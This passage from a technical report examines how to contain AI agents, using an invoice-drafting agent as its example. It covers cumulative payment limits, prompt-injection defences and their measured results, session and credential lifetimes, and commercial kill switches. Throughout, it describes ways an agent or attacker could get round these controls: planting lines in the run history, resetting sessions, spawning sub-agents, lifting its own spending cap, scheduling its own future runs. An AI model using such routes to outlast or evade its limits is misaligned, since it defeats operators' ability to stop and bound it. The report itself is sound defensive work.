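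Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions also need an accurate record of those actions. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs against five general rules, such as one requiring approval before a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful attacks in a set of AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of that model's harmless runs. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the invoice agent's work, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo recordings contained no approvals, so a rule that required approval before a payment would flag every payment.

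An attacker may also be able to write into the record. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple rule that accepted a payee if the name had appeared earlier in the run. A single planted line defeated the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They closed the gap by requiring the name to come from the lookup that should have produced it, which neither reduced detection nor added false alarms. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a similar rule that permits a transfer only to an account that a successful balance lookup returned within the past hour.

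### A cumulative payment limit

AgentCore's rules that depend on earlier events in a session use Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the policy engine records each session's events and can count them or add up their values over a period of up to 24 hours. One example refuses a transfer if it would bring the total for a five-minute period to 3,000 or more. If someone requests three transfers of 1,000 in that period, the first two go through and the third doesn't.

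The company could set a similar limit on the invoice agent's drafts. If a is the amount now requested, A is the total the gateway has already authorised in the period, and L is the limit, the gateway refuses the call when

A + a ≥ L

With L set at £12,000, a session might go like this:

| Draft requested | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £4,900 | £4,900 | Allow |
| £3,600 | £8,500 | Allow |
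| £2,800 | £11,300 | Allow |
| £1,500 | £12,800 | Refuse |
| £600 | £11,900 | Allow |

Every draft is below the £5,000 ceiling, so a rule that checked each call separately would have allowed all five. The refused draft doesn't count towards the total, because AgentCore records a request event only for calls that it authorises. An authorised draft counts even if the accounting system then fails to create it. *Agenra* also counts usage before the tool runs, because nobody may know whether a failed call had an effect. A few technical failures can therefore use up the limit before the work is done.

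The period has to cover the whole session. With a five-minute period, the agent could draft just under £12,000, wait for those drafts to drop out of the calculation, and start again. Over a 30-minute session, that adds up to nearly £72,000.

Starting a new session resets the total. In AgentCore, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and AWS warns that such limits won't stop a determined caller, who can choose a new one. A component that the agent can't influence should assign the identifier. AgentCore's maximum period is shorter than a week, so for a weekly limit the company would need to keep the total in the accounting system. Adding or updating a history rule, even to tighten the limit, also resets the total, because it ends the active sessions and their replacements start with an empty history.

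Limits can interact unexpectedly. *Agenra* describes an agent that may delete file A once and file B once, under two separate permissions. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first and the system counts this against the widened permission, the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time, which the original permissions did not allow. *Agenra* can check such changes before they take effect, though its proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time. If an agent makes several calls at once, the gateway must update the total after each call before checking the next, or two calls could both pass against the same old total.

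### After a refusal

When the gateway refuses the £1,500 draft, the agent's next step depends partly on the information it gets about the refusal. Sapien gives the agent the policy at the start. After a refusal, it names the argument that failed and shows the test's code. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, Sapien refused 233 calls by agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents recovered from 84% of these refusals within one retry.

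The agent recovered from refusals much less often in AgentDojo's shorter tasks, where an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. Most of these refusals blocked the main change the user had asked for, such as a new payment amount, so the agent had no other way to finish.

KAIJU doesn't tell the agent why an action was refused, only that a step failed. A model then suggests another approach. Guerin and Guerin want to stop an attacker from learning the policy by trial and error, and cite research in which attackers adapted to 12 defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, but those defences relied on models or filters. Secrecy helps when a gate looks for suspicious patterns, as KAIJU's does for general-purpose shell commands, but a rule that limits payment to the supplier's account is just as strong if the attacker knows it. KAIJU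 also has no way to ask the user for help during a task. A refusal that gives the reason is more useful for the invoice agent, because the agent can then put the invoice on the list for a person and move on.

AgentCap returns the reason but lowers the agent's trust score by 30% for each refusal. From the default starting score of 0.8, three refusals in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. Below 0.3, the system revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it. This contains an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but it can be hard on an honest one. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, and each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the current score and 1. After one refusal, the score needs n normal outcomes to recover, where

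1 − 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.8

The smallest n is 79. At ten calls a minute, a single mistaken refusal would keep the invoice agent from making payments for about eight minutes.

### Measured protection and cost

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, Tiffany et al., and Ameur et al. tested their systems against attacks, while Guerin and Guerin measured only speed and answer quality. InjecAgent, in the second row, is another benchmark of attacks through planted text.

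| System | Test and models | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate tasks | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, 949 attacks; GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | Success fell from 45.6% to 5.1% (GPT-4o) and from 33.2% to 0% (GPT-5.4) | Completion fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points | Under 0.2 milliseconds for each type of check |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, 1,054 attacks; GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | Success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% (GPT-4o) and from 12.0% to 0% (GPT-5.4) | Completion fell by 11.7 and 5.9 percentage points | As above |
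| Sapien | AgentDojo, 949 attacks; two Gemini and two Claude models | Policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% | Agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks | 43 to 100 seconds per task to write the policy |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, 212 attacks; Gemini 3.8 Flash | Policies ruled out 64.6% | Success rate within 4% of an unrestricted agent's | 131 seconds per task in total, or 24% |
| IntentFlow | 200 artificial attacks; the researchers supplied the correct intent | Blocked 88% | 246 of 250 tasks went through | Median of 64 milliseconds per call |
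| KAIJU | 127 general questions and 40 timed queries; GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | No attack tests | No comparison without the gate | Under 1 millisecond for the gate |

Sapien's figures are a better guide to how much the policy itself protects, even though AgentCap's zeros look better. AgentCap's tests ran real models, and many of the attacks failed against these even with no protection. Only a third of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.4, for example. For Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and counted an attack as blocked only if no permitted sequence of calls could achieve its goal.

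The Toolathlon result is also more relevant to payments than the AgentDojo one, because the Toolathlon attacks used tools that the task required, as invoice fraud does. On AgentDojo, a simple list of allowed tools for each task stopped 83% to 87% of attacks, because many of them needed a tool unrelated to the task. On Toolathlon, the list stopped 32.4% of attacks. Sapien stopped twice as many but still missed about a third.

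AgentCap was tested on AgentDojo with policies written by hand from the tool and task descriptions and left unchanged throughout. A company could do the same for a weekly invoice run. For open-ended work, it would need policies written on the spot, which tend to be too loose or too tight. Progent, an existing system in which a model generates policies during the task, completed 68.0% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Progent's policies often refused legitimate tool-call arguments that the model had not foreseen.

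Leong also tested enforcement outside the model, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 18.5% of trials without a defence and in none of 750 trials with full enforcement.

Judging by these measurements, speed is little reason to leave out exact checks. At AgentCap's rate, issuing and verifying a token for each of the invoice agent's 300 calls would add less than a tenth of a second to the half-hour session. Model calls are the slow part. Sapien's exact checks take under a millisecond, but writing the policy took about two thirds of its total time on AgentDojo. Reusing a reviewed template would avoid most of that delay.

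### Actions that fit the purpose and still do harm

The main objection to intent policies is that an agent can do the kind of task it was asked to do and still cause harm. *AIRGuard* (2026) explains why an action isn't necessarily safe just because its arguments are valid and the reason for it is plausible. An email address may be correctly written and appear in a relevant document but not belong to an authorised recipient, and an instruction can sound like routine compliance work but require access that the task doesn't need.

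Tests of IntentFlow support the objection to simple checks. Ameur and colleagues built 200 attacks that used the right tool with a wrong value, such as a different recipient or file. A check that compared only the type of action with the user's request stopped none of them, because the type matched even when, for example, an email was going to the wrong person.

One approach is to check the values as well. IntentFlow requires that the user's request authorises each value and that the value comes from an acceptable source. Checking only the source let 50.5% of the attacks through, and comparing only the main values with the request let 37% through. The full system, which also resolves the names of destinations and inspects database queries, let 12% through.

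Actions need to be compared with the request because a trusted source can supply the wrong value. If the user asks the agent to email a manager and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, a check on sources finds nothing wrong. In 50 attacks of this kind, a check on sources alone stopped none, and IntentFlow stopped all of them. The invoice agent could make an equivalent mistake by paying a genuine supplier for another supplier's invoice, and a rule that accepts any account in the register would allow it.

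These results are close to a best case. The researchers gave the system the correct interpretation of each request and told it which documents were malicious and which arguments were sensitive. When IntentFlow had to identify the sensitive arguments itself, on tools from other developers, it missed 25.9% of those that could redirect a call. Strict checking also blocked legitimate work when the system couldn't match a destination to the request. In one set of 30 such requests, only 14 went through. That rose to 28 when a person could confirm the doubtful ones, but the researchers simulated a person who always answered correctly, unlike the people in Yan's study.

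Some values, such as the account number on a bill, appear only in the document, so they can't be checked against the request. A genuine number looks the same as one that an attacker has planted. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sends such cases to a model, along with the request, the proposed call, recent calls and an extract from the source. The model may detect a suspicious instruction next to the number, but it has to process text that an attacker may have written. Sapien also uses a model for questions that can't be settled by exact rules, and limits the damage by letting the model's answer restrict a policy but never widen it. The invoice agent avoids this problem for existing suppliers by taking their account details from the register. A person would need to verify a new supplier's account.

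The objection is strongest for content. All 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow changed the content of a message, calendar entry or file but not its destination. Tiffany and colleagues found the same weakness in Sapien, where 82% of the attacks that remained possible on AgentDojo and 84% of those on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text. An exact rule can't check whether a report is true, even if it ensures that the report goes to the right person.

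*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that private data can leak even when every call matches the user's intent, for example if the agent reads a confidential record and includes it in an email it was asked to send. The paper proposes labelling sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any call that would send it to an unauthorised destination. This check doesn't require a judgement about meaning, but it does depend on correct labels.

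Labels would not catch a false invoice that matches a genuine purchase order. To check whether the supplier delivered the goods, the company would have to give the gateway access to delivery records and add a rule that compares each draft with them.

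## Time limits that the agent cannot extend

Some harmful calls pass every check, and the length of the session then determines how many of them an agent can make. For the invoice agent, the maximum is 300 calls in half an hour. If k sessions run at once, each lasting T seconds with s seconds between calls, the most they can make is

N = k × T ÷ s

Ten copies of the invoice agent could make 3,000 calls in the half hour and draft up to £15 million in payments.

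The formula is correct only if calls are six seconds apart, which is how fast this agent works. A faster model, or one that sends several calls together, would make more than 300 calls well before the half hour ended. To enforce a limit of 300, the gateway has to count the calls or refuse any that come less than six seconds after the last. It also has to limit how many sessions can run at once.

### What each kind of limit bounds

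| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long the session can act | How much the agent does in that time |
| Idle time | How long an unused session stays available | How long a busy session runs |
| Number of calls | How many actions the agent takes | The size of each action |
| Tokens | How much text the model reads and writes | The effect of each call |
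| Money | The bill for running the agent | The money that the agent handles |

An idle limit doesn't cap a session's total length. In AgentCore, each new request restarts the idle timer, so a session in regular use never reaches the limit, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. "Idle" also doesn't always mean that work has stopped. Anthropic's *Session operations*, a guide to its agent service, warns that a session can be idle while a workflow it started is still open.

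Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, offers a limit on agents' working time. Docker's *Budget* explains that the limit counts only the time agents spend on their turns, because an ordinary clock could run out while the user was on a coffee break. This is convenient for the user but weak as a security limit, because a session with ten minutes of working time could stay open for days and keep any credentials it holds.

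Token limits have a less obvious flaw. Because each call resends a longer prompt, token use grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and each call adds 500. Leaving out the model's own output and any shortening of the prompt, n calls use

5,000n + 250n(n − 1)

tokens. A limit of one million tokens then allows 54 calls, and a limit of two million allows 80. Someone who doubles the limit to give the agent twice as much work will get only about half as much again.

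A spending limit caps the organisation's bill from its AI provider. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap that counts the price of tokens, web searches at $10 per 1,000, and running time at $0.08 an hour. Half an hour of running time costs four cents, and drafting a £5,000 payment costs no more than drafting one for £5. Spending caps need a price for every model. Docker's system warns the user about a model with no known price but adds nothing to the total for it, while Anthropic's service refuses to start a capped session with such a model.

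A limit on calls comes closest to bounding the harm, especially if different calls have different limits, as with AgentCap's tokens. The invoice agent needs limits on both calls and elapsed time, because otherwise a slow agent with a few calls left could keep its access indefinitely.

### Where the clock sits and who may renew it

The clock has to run on a component that the agent can't change, such as the host machine, the gateway or the service that issues credentials. AWS starts its maximum-lifetime timer when it creates the session's machine, and nobody can reset it. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on programming tasks in the background, can run for at most 59 minutes. *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes this as "a hard limit that cannot be extended or bypassed".

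Customers can set a shorter limit for Copilot in a settings file, but that file is in the repository (the project's store of code) that the agent works on, so a reviewer should treat any change the agent proposes to the file as a request for more time. GitHub's own 59-minute limit doesn't depend on the file.

Who can extend a limit matters as much as where the clock runs. On Anthropic's service, a program with access to the session can raise or remove a spending cap with one request, and the paused work then resumes automatically. If the agent obtained the key for such requests, it could lift its own cap. OpenAI advises users of its hosted agents to keep the main key outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Docker requires the configuration to be edited before a stopped run can have a larger budget, which helps only if the agent can't edit that configuration itself.

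The agent may ask for more time and explain why, but the decision should come from a person or program outside the session that can see what the agent has done so far. Copilot's command-line version takes a sensible approach to spending limits. A user who is present when a session reaches its limit can raise the limit and continue, while an unattended run ends (GitHub, *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK*, 2026).

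### Three ways to enforce the limit

**The host can end the process.** AWS runs each AgentCore session in its own small virtual machine, called a microVM, and shuts the machine down when time runs out. This also stops any other program the agent has started there. The shutdown can take up to 15 seconds while logging and other processes finish, so a cautious company would allow for two or three more calls. Ending the process doesn't stop jobs the agent has started on other machines or prevent the use of credentials it has copied to them.

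**The credentials can expire.** Services then reject the agent's calls, wherever they come from, even if its process keeps running. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed AgentCap's tokens so that the gateway can verify their signatures without contacting the issuer. The gateway checks the expiry time before each call. They acknowledge that this check doesn't distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call made before the token expires.

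Expiry times have to match the end of the session. If the invoice agent receives a one-hour credential in minute 29, the credential remains valid for 59 minutes after the session should have ended, long enough for 590 more calls. The issuer can prevent this by setting

expiry = min(time of issue + normal lifetime, end of session)

**A lease is permission that lapses unless an outside party renews it.** *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* treats its session policy as a lease and issues a new one for each step of a longer task. The gateway might grant the invoice agent permission for two minutes at a time, with a monitoring program renewing it every minute. If the monitoring program crashes, the agent can make at most 20 more calls. With only a 30-minute limit, it could continue unmonitored for the rest of the 30 minutes.

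A lease limits how long an agent can act after supervision fails, but it also needs a maximum lifetime because someone could keep renewing it forever. Leases also make the work depend on the monitoring program, since the agent stops if its lease isn't renewed in time. A two-minute lease allows at most one missed renewal. A longer lease allows more, but can leave the agent unsupervised for longer. For a task that only drafts payments, stopping because of a brief outage is a minor drawback.

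### Lifetimes on the main platforms

Commercial platforms mostly limit sessions to save computing costs. AWS describes its settings as a way to clean up idle sessions and stop machines from consuming resources indefinitely. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* describes a service that releases the machine when a session goes idle but saves its files so the agent can continue later. Longer runs have become a selling point. *What's new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (Clark, 2026) suggests that customers let Google's agents run a week-long sales sequence without constant human intervention. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that AWS added its longest-running option in August 2026.

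| Platform | Documented limit | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore on microVMs (AWS) | 15 minutes idle by default; 8 hours in total at most | The session can resume on a new machine |
| AgentCore on Instances (AWS) | 15 minutes idle by default; 14 days in total at most | The session can resume on a new machine |
| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | 59 minutes in total | The session stops |
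| Agent Runtime (Clark) | 7 days of continuous running | A separate memory service can carry information into later tasks |
| Foundry hosted agents (Microsoft) | 15 minutes idle; sessions last up to 30 days | The next request after an idle period restores the files |
| OpenAI hosted sandboxes (OpenAI) | One hour without activity or automatic renewal | OpenAI may delete the sandbox |
| OpenAI Code Interpreter (OpenAI) | 20 minutes unused | The container expires |

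GitHub's limit is the strictest in the table, but it may not cover every Copilot session. GitHub applies the one-hour timeout to stuck sessions on GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs, but Copilot can now also work in a separate cloud sandbox.

The defaults are far too long for the invoice agent. At ten calls a minute, it could make 4,800 calls in eight hours and 201,600 in 14 days. AWS suggests an eight-hour maximum for batch processing, which would include an invoice run, but accepts any value from one minute upwards. The company can therefore set the maximum to 30 minutes, provided the idle limit is no longer than that.

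A time limit on a session doesn't automatically shorten the lifetimes of the credentials it uses. The research prototypes use credentials that last seconds or minutes. Google instead ties an agent's access to the environment it runs in, which Clark says reduces the risk from stolen tokens. A company that sets a 30-minute session limit still has to check when every key and token the session uses expires.

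### How work outlasts the limit

The agent or a fault could disable a time limit in the agent's own program, just as it could disable other rules in the harness. Such a limit can also take effect too late. Docker checks its budgets between turns and doesn't interrupt a running tool, so a three-hour command would run to completion even with a ten-minute budget. The fix is to put a timeout on each tool call and have the host end the session at a fixed time, whatever the harness is doing.

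Automatic renewal can keep a session running past its intended limit without anyone deciding to extend it. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes receive regular signals that keep them running, even between turns, and the one-hour countdown begins only when both these signals and the agent's activity have stopped. Closing the stream of updates doesn't cancel the task, so a user who closes the window may wrongly assume that the agent has stopped. The application should set its own end time that renewals can't change, and delete the session at that time.

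Resumption is harder to deal with because it is useful. An agent that has spent an hour learning about a project shouldn't have to start again, so most platforms let it continue. Anthropic describes containers that shut down when idle and reload the session from storage when the user returns. Deleting a session on Anthropic's managed service removes the sandbox and the history but leaves separate memory stores intact. In Docker's system, a new session gets a fresh budget. An agent limited to 30 minutes per session could therefore work all day, using its notes from the previous session each time.

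This can be fixed by attaching the limit to the task. The gateway gives each task an identifier that the agent can't choose, and adds up the time and calls of every session that works on it. Once the task has used its allowance, a person has to approve any further session. The new session should also get its permissions from the gateway, never from the old notes, which could contain planted text like the text in Leong's tests.

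Work can also start long after a session has ended. Copilot can run on a schedule or in response to events such as a new bug report, and Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists recurring runs among the service's features. On Anthropic's service, a spending cap on a scheduled job applies to each run separately, so a $20 cap on an hourly job allows $480 a day. To prevent an agent from arranging its own future work, the intent policy should treat scheduling as a separate kind of action and forbid it by default. If the work needs a schedule, a person should approve it, with an end date and a cap on total spending across all runs.

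If each agent gets its own limit, a run could use its maximum many times over by creating more agents and handing them work. Docker prevents this by making all the agents in a run share one budget. Anthropic and GitHub also count the work of every agent in a session towards a single cap. A session can still exceed a shared cap, because requests already under way finish. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent cap stops at 53 cents. The excess can be as much as one model request for each agent running in parallel.

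AgentCap applies the same idea to permissions. When an agent passes a token to another, the new token must cover the same action and resource, and

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where b is the number of calls allowed, e is the expiry time and d is the number of times the token can be passed on. The primed values belong to the new token. The second agent can never keep its permission longer than the first, and the chain has to end because d shrinks at every step. But these conditions compare each new token only with its parent. An agent with ten calls left could satisfy them by giving five others ten calls each, 50 in all, so the gateway also needs a shared count.

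Finally, a limit can expire halfway through a change. If an agent is moving customer records between two systems, stopping it after it copies the records but before it deletes the originals leaves two sets. The invoice agent is less exposed to this problem because only the last of the three calls for each invoice changes anything. Other tasks can also prepare everything first, then make the change in a single call that either succeeds completely or has no effect.

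Where that isn't possible, the gateway can reject new changes shortly before the deadline and use the remaining time to finish those under way. Similarly, once a session reaches Anthropic's spending cap, the service accepts results and confirmations for work in progress but rejects new instructions. With a time limit, this closing period must be longer than the longest change, and the host must still end the session at the deadline. Even then, some changes will remain half-finished and need repair.

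### What short limits cost

Tight limits also stop legitimate work, especially the hardest tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this effect by giving agents different token budgets for the same tasks. It reported the results as 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours.

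About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. In a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. AISI also compared the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on each task. It found that the tokens required rise roughly in proportion to the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, although individual tasks vary widely around the trend. AISI has tested this trend only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

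The benefit of a larger budget depends heavily on the type of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper on this research, compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
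| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

Short limits can still reduce performance in software engineering. The gains there were small, but the typical budgets for those two benchmarks are already large, and AISI found that going from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. HealthBench is the clearest case where a tight limit barely reduces performance. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

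McFadyen and colleagues estimated that the usual 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench corresponds to about 7.3 million tokens. At that pace, a 30-minute session would use about 1.1 million tokens. The 50 million tokens in AISI's largest comparison would take nearly 23 hours, far beyond the limits on Copilot or AgentCore's microVMs. The pace varies with the model and the task, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that half an hour suits routine work much better than a difficult investigation.

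GitHub advises breaking tasks that need more than 59 minutes into smaller ones. This gives people a natural point to review the work, and it suits tasks where each part produces something complete, such as one corrected function. It works less well when the agent has to build up an understanding of the whole problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a token budget among several separate attempts was least effective on tasks in environments that keep their state, such as a command line or a code repository. Those attempts each started afresh, so sessions that pass on their progress should lose less.

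AISI's finding also supports time limits as a security measure. If an agent with 2.5 million tokens can complete only tasks that take a person two hours, an attacker who hijacks it can't use it for a 14-hour operation within the same session. That protection weakens as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, and needed fewer output tokens to do so on four. A company should review its limits when it changes the model, even if the task stays the same.

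### Choosing a limit

AWS recommends monitoring how long sessions last and adjusting the limits to match. The company should do this separately for each kind of task, using runs that a person has checked, because a single limit based on the average across invoice matching and debugging would be too long for one and too short for the other.

Suppose the company has records of 200 satisfactory invoice runs:

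| Limit | Runs that would have finished | Calls possible in one session |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 176 | 200 |
| 30 minutes | 196 | 300 |
| 45 minutes | 199 | 450 |
| 60 minutes | 200 | 600 |

Raising the limit from 20 to 30 minutes lets 20 more runs finish and adds 100 possible calls. Raising it from 30 to 45 minutes lets only three more finish and adds 150 calls. Thirty minutes is therefore a reasonable choice, and a person can approve extra time for the four runs in 200 that need it. Extra time makes no difference in a normal run, because the session ends when the last invoice is done. It matters only when something has gone wrong and the agent keeps acting.

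The distribution shows how much time the work needs, but the company also has to decide how much damage it could accept. If it would tolerate at most £1 million in wrongly drafted payments, a 30-minute session is too long even though it suits the work, because it allows 300 calls at £5,000 each. Shortening the session to 20 minutes would keep the total within £1 million but interrupt 24 runs in 200. A limit of 200 drafts would do the same without interrupting any runs, provided none has more than 200 invoices.

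It also helps to know which runs exceed the limit. If all four come at the end of the month, when there are more invoices, the cause is the workload. At three calls and 18 seconds per invoice, 80 invoices take 24 minutes and 150 take 45, so the host could count the invoices at the start and set the limit accordingly. The limit would still need a fixed maximum, because otherwise anyone who can send the company invoices could lengthen the session.

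Records from sessions that already had a time limit don't show how long the interrupted tasks would have taken. If the limit was 20 minutes, a task that needed 21 minutes and one that needed two hours both appear as 20-minute failures. The company can find out how long such tasks take by running a sample with a generous limit, under close supervision and with permission to draft payments but not release them.

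## Where a stop command can take effect

To end a session before its time limit expires, an operator needs a command that reaches a component able to stop it. The command can take effect at five points: the running process, the agent's credentials, the gateway for its tool calls, its network connection and its access to the model. Stopping the agent at only one point still allows some of its work to continue, so an operator may need to use more than one.

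In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for the analysis, though that share may overstate the problem because people are less likely to report a harm that somebody stopped early. In cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, people mostly lacked clear authority to step in, but with agents and robots they mostly lacked the technical means. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where a halt is possible.

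### What each cut stops

Ending the process stops the harness, so it sends no more prompts and carries out no more tool calls. The operator has to do this from the host machine. A weaker measure is to cancel the run through the agent's framework, the software library the harness is built on. Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*, including Microsoft's and OpenAI's. In every one, a tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which the cancellation didn't interrupt. Operators usually can't see how each tool runs, so they can't tell whether cancelling will stop it.

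As with a time limit, work that the process has handed to other systems can continue after the process ends. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists remote tasks, queues, scheduled jobs and other credentials among the ways the process's authority can outlast it. Many systems also restart a program automatically when it stops unexpectedly, so the operator has to turn off the automatic restart too.

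An operator can withdraw an agent's credentials without knowing which machine the agent is on. How quickly this takes effect depends on the services that accept the credentials. If a service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it will accept a withdrawn token until the token expires. The agent may also have used its token to obtain others, which the operator has to find and withdraw separately unless the system links them. Withdrawing credentials also doesn't prevent the agent from deleting files on its own machine, since that requires no token.

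A tool gateway can refuse an agent's next call whatever credentials the agent holds, and can stop one session without affecting the rest. Khan's SoundGate, a gate of this kind placed outside the frameworks, blocked every late or unapproved action that the tests had found on the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. Like any enforcement point, a gateway protects only the paths it covers. The model can also keep producing text and incurring charges while the gateway refuses its calls.

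If the gateway holds the credentials, closing it to an agent also stops the agent from using them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes MiniScope, a system that makes requests on behalf of a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. An operator who closes the gateway to such an agent doesn't have to search for copied credentials.

Cutting the network separates the agent from its remote tools, from other agents and from any model that runs elsewhere. It doesn't stop a program on the same machine from changing local files, and some of those changes may spread when the connection returns. The cut also has to isolate the machine the agent runs on. If the invoice agent runs on a cloud provider's servers, disconnecting the clerk's computer only stops the clerk from seeing the session.

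Without the model, the harness gets no more tool calls to carry out, so the invoice agent could finish the call already under way and would then stop. But a script that the agent has already started doesn't need the model and can keep running. Developers also sometimes set a harness to switch to a second provider when the first one fails, and a deliberate cut may trigger that switch just as an outage would.

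| Place of the cut | What stops at once | What continues | What the operator must control beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The harness and its tool calls on that machine | Work handed to other machines, queues or sub-agents; use of copied credentials | The host machine and anything that restarts the process |
| Credentials | New logins, and calls to services that check for withdrawn tokens | Tokens at other services until they expire; separately issued credentials; local actions | The issuer, a list of all the agent's credentials, and how each service checks them |
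| Tool gateway | The next call that reaches the gateway | Calls by other routes; the model's output and its cost | Every route to the tools |
| Network | Traffic to remote models, tools and agents | Local programs and file changes; copies on other networks | Every connection the machine can use |
| Model access | New tool calls | Scripts already running; agents that switch to another model | The model gateway and the keys to every model |

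None of the five recalls an in-flight action, which another system has already accepted.

For the invoice agent, the gateway is the best place to apply a stop command first, because it can refuse the agent's next call without disturbing anyone else's work. Withdrawing the session's credentials then blocks calls that bypass the gateway, and shutting down the machine stops any scripts. Cutting off access to the network or the model is a useful backup, for example if the gateway has failed.

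### Three commercial kill switches

Okta, MuleSoft and CrowdStrike all sell something called a kill switch for agents, but the three products cut at different places.

Okta manages logins and access rights for other companies, and its kill switch works on credentials. According to Okta's undated support page, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but existing ones remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. A token with 20 minutes left would let the invoice agent make 200 more calls.

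Disabling only the agent's record prevents the agent from authenticating, according to Okta's developer page *AI agents*, but Okta's help pages say this leaves its credentials and linked applications unchanged. Disabling a shared authorisation server would presumably cut off other agents that rely on it. Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a compilation of the company's announcements, lists an October function that puts several tool servers behind one authorisation server.

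Okta's announcement of its 2026 products presents a function called Universal Logout as a kill switch that can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens, but Okta's support page describes revoking tokens as a separate manual step. A customer should therefore test which tokens stop working and when. Automatic triggers were only planned when Okta wrote that page.

MuleSoft, which makes software that connects a company's systems, announced in an undated post that its Agent Kill Switch was generally available. According to MuleSoft, the switch can stop a single request, a session, one agent instance, or an entire tenant, which is a customer's whole area on the platform. In another post, MuleSoft explains that operators can also choose between a hard stop, which cuts traffic immediately, and a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish. Administrators can reverse a stop, and the system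 logs each one.

MuleSoft's manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower switch that blocks an agent at a model proxy, a gateway between agents and language models. This cuts off the agent's access to the model but leaves its credentials for other services in place. The switch works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and only on proxies where an administrator has applied the kill switch policy. According to the launch post, no proxy will carry a quarantined agent's traffic, but that is true only if administrators have applied the policy to every proxy. The manual explains how to quarantine and restore an agent, but not how to stop a single request, session or tenant.

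CrowdStrike, a security company, already has monitoring software on its customers' computers. In September 2026 Shipley, a CrowdStrike representative, told the technology news site SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least not in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike announced one on 3 November. According to its press release, an authorised administrator can stop an agent, prevent it from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the corporate network.

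According to the release, the switch is available now, but some of its main functions were still planned. The agent stops "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", so the switch could not yet end the process on the computer where the agent runs. According to CrowdStrike's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, the gateway function cuts off access to chosen models and providers, and stopping agents by type is "coming soon". Until then, an administrator who blocks a model to stop the invoice agent may also stop other agents that use the same model.

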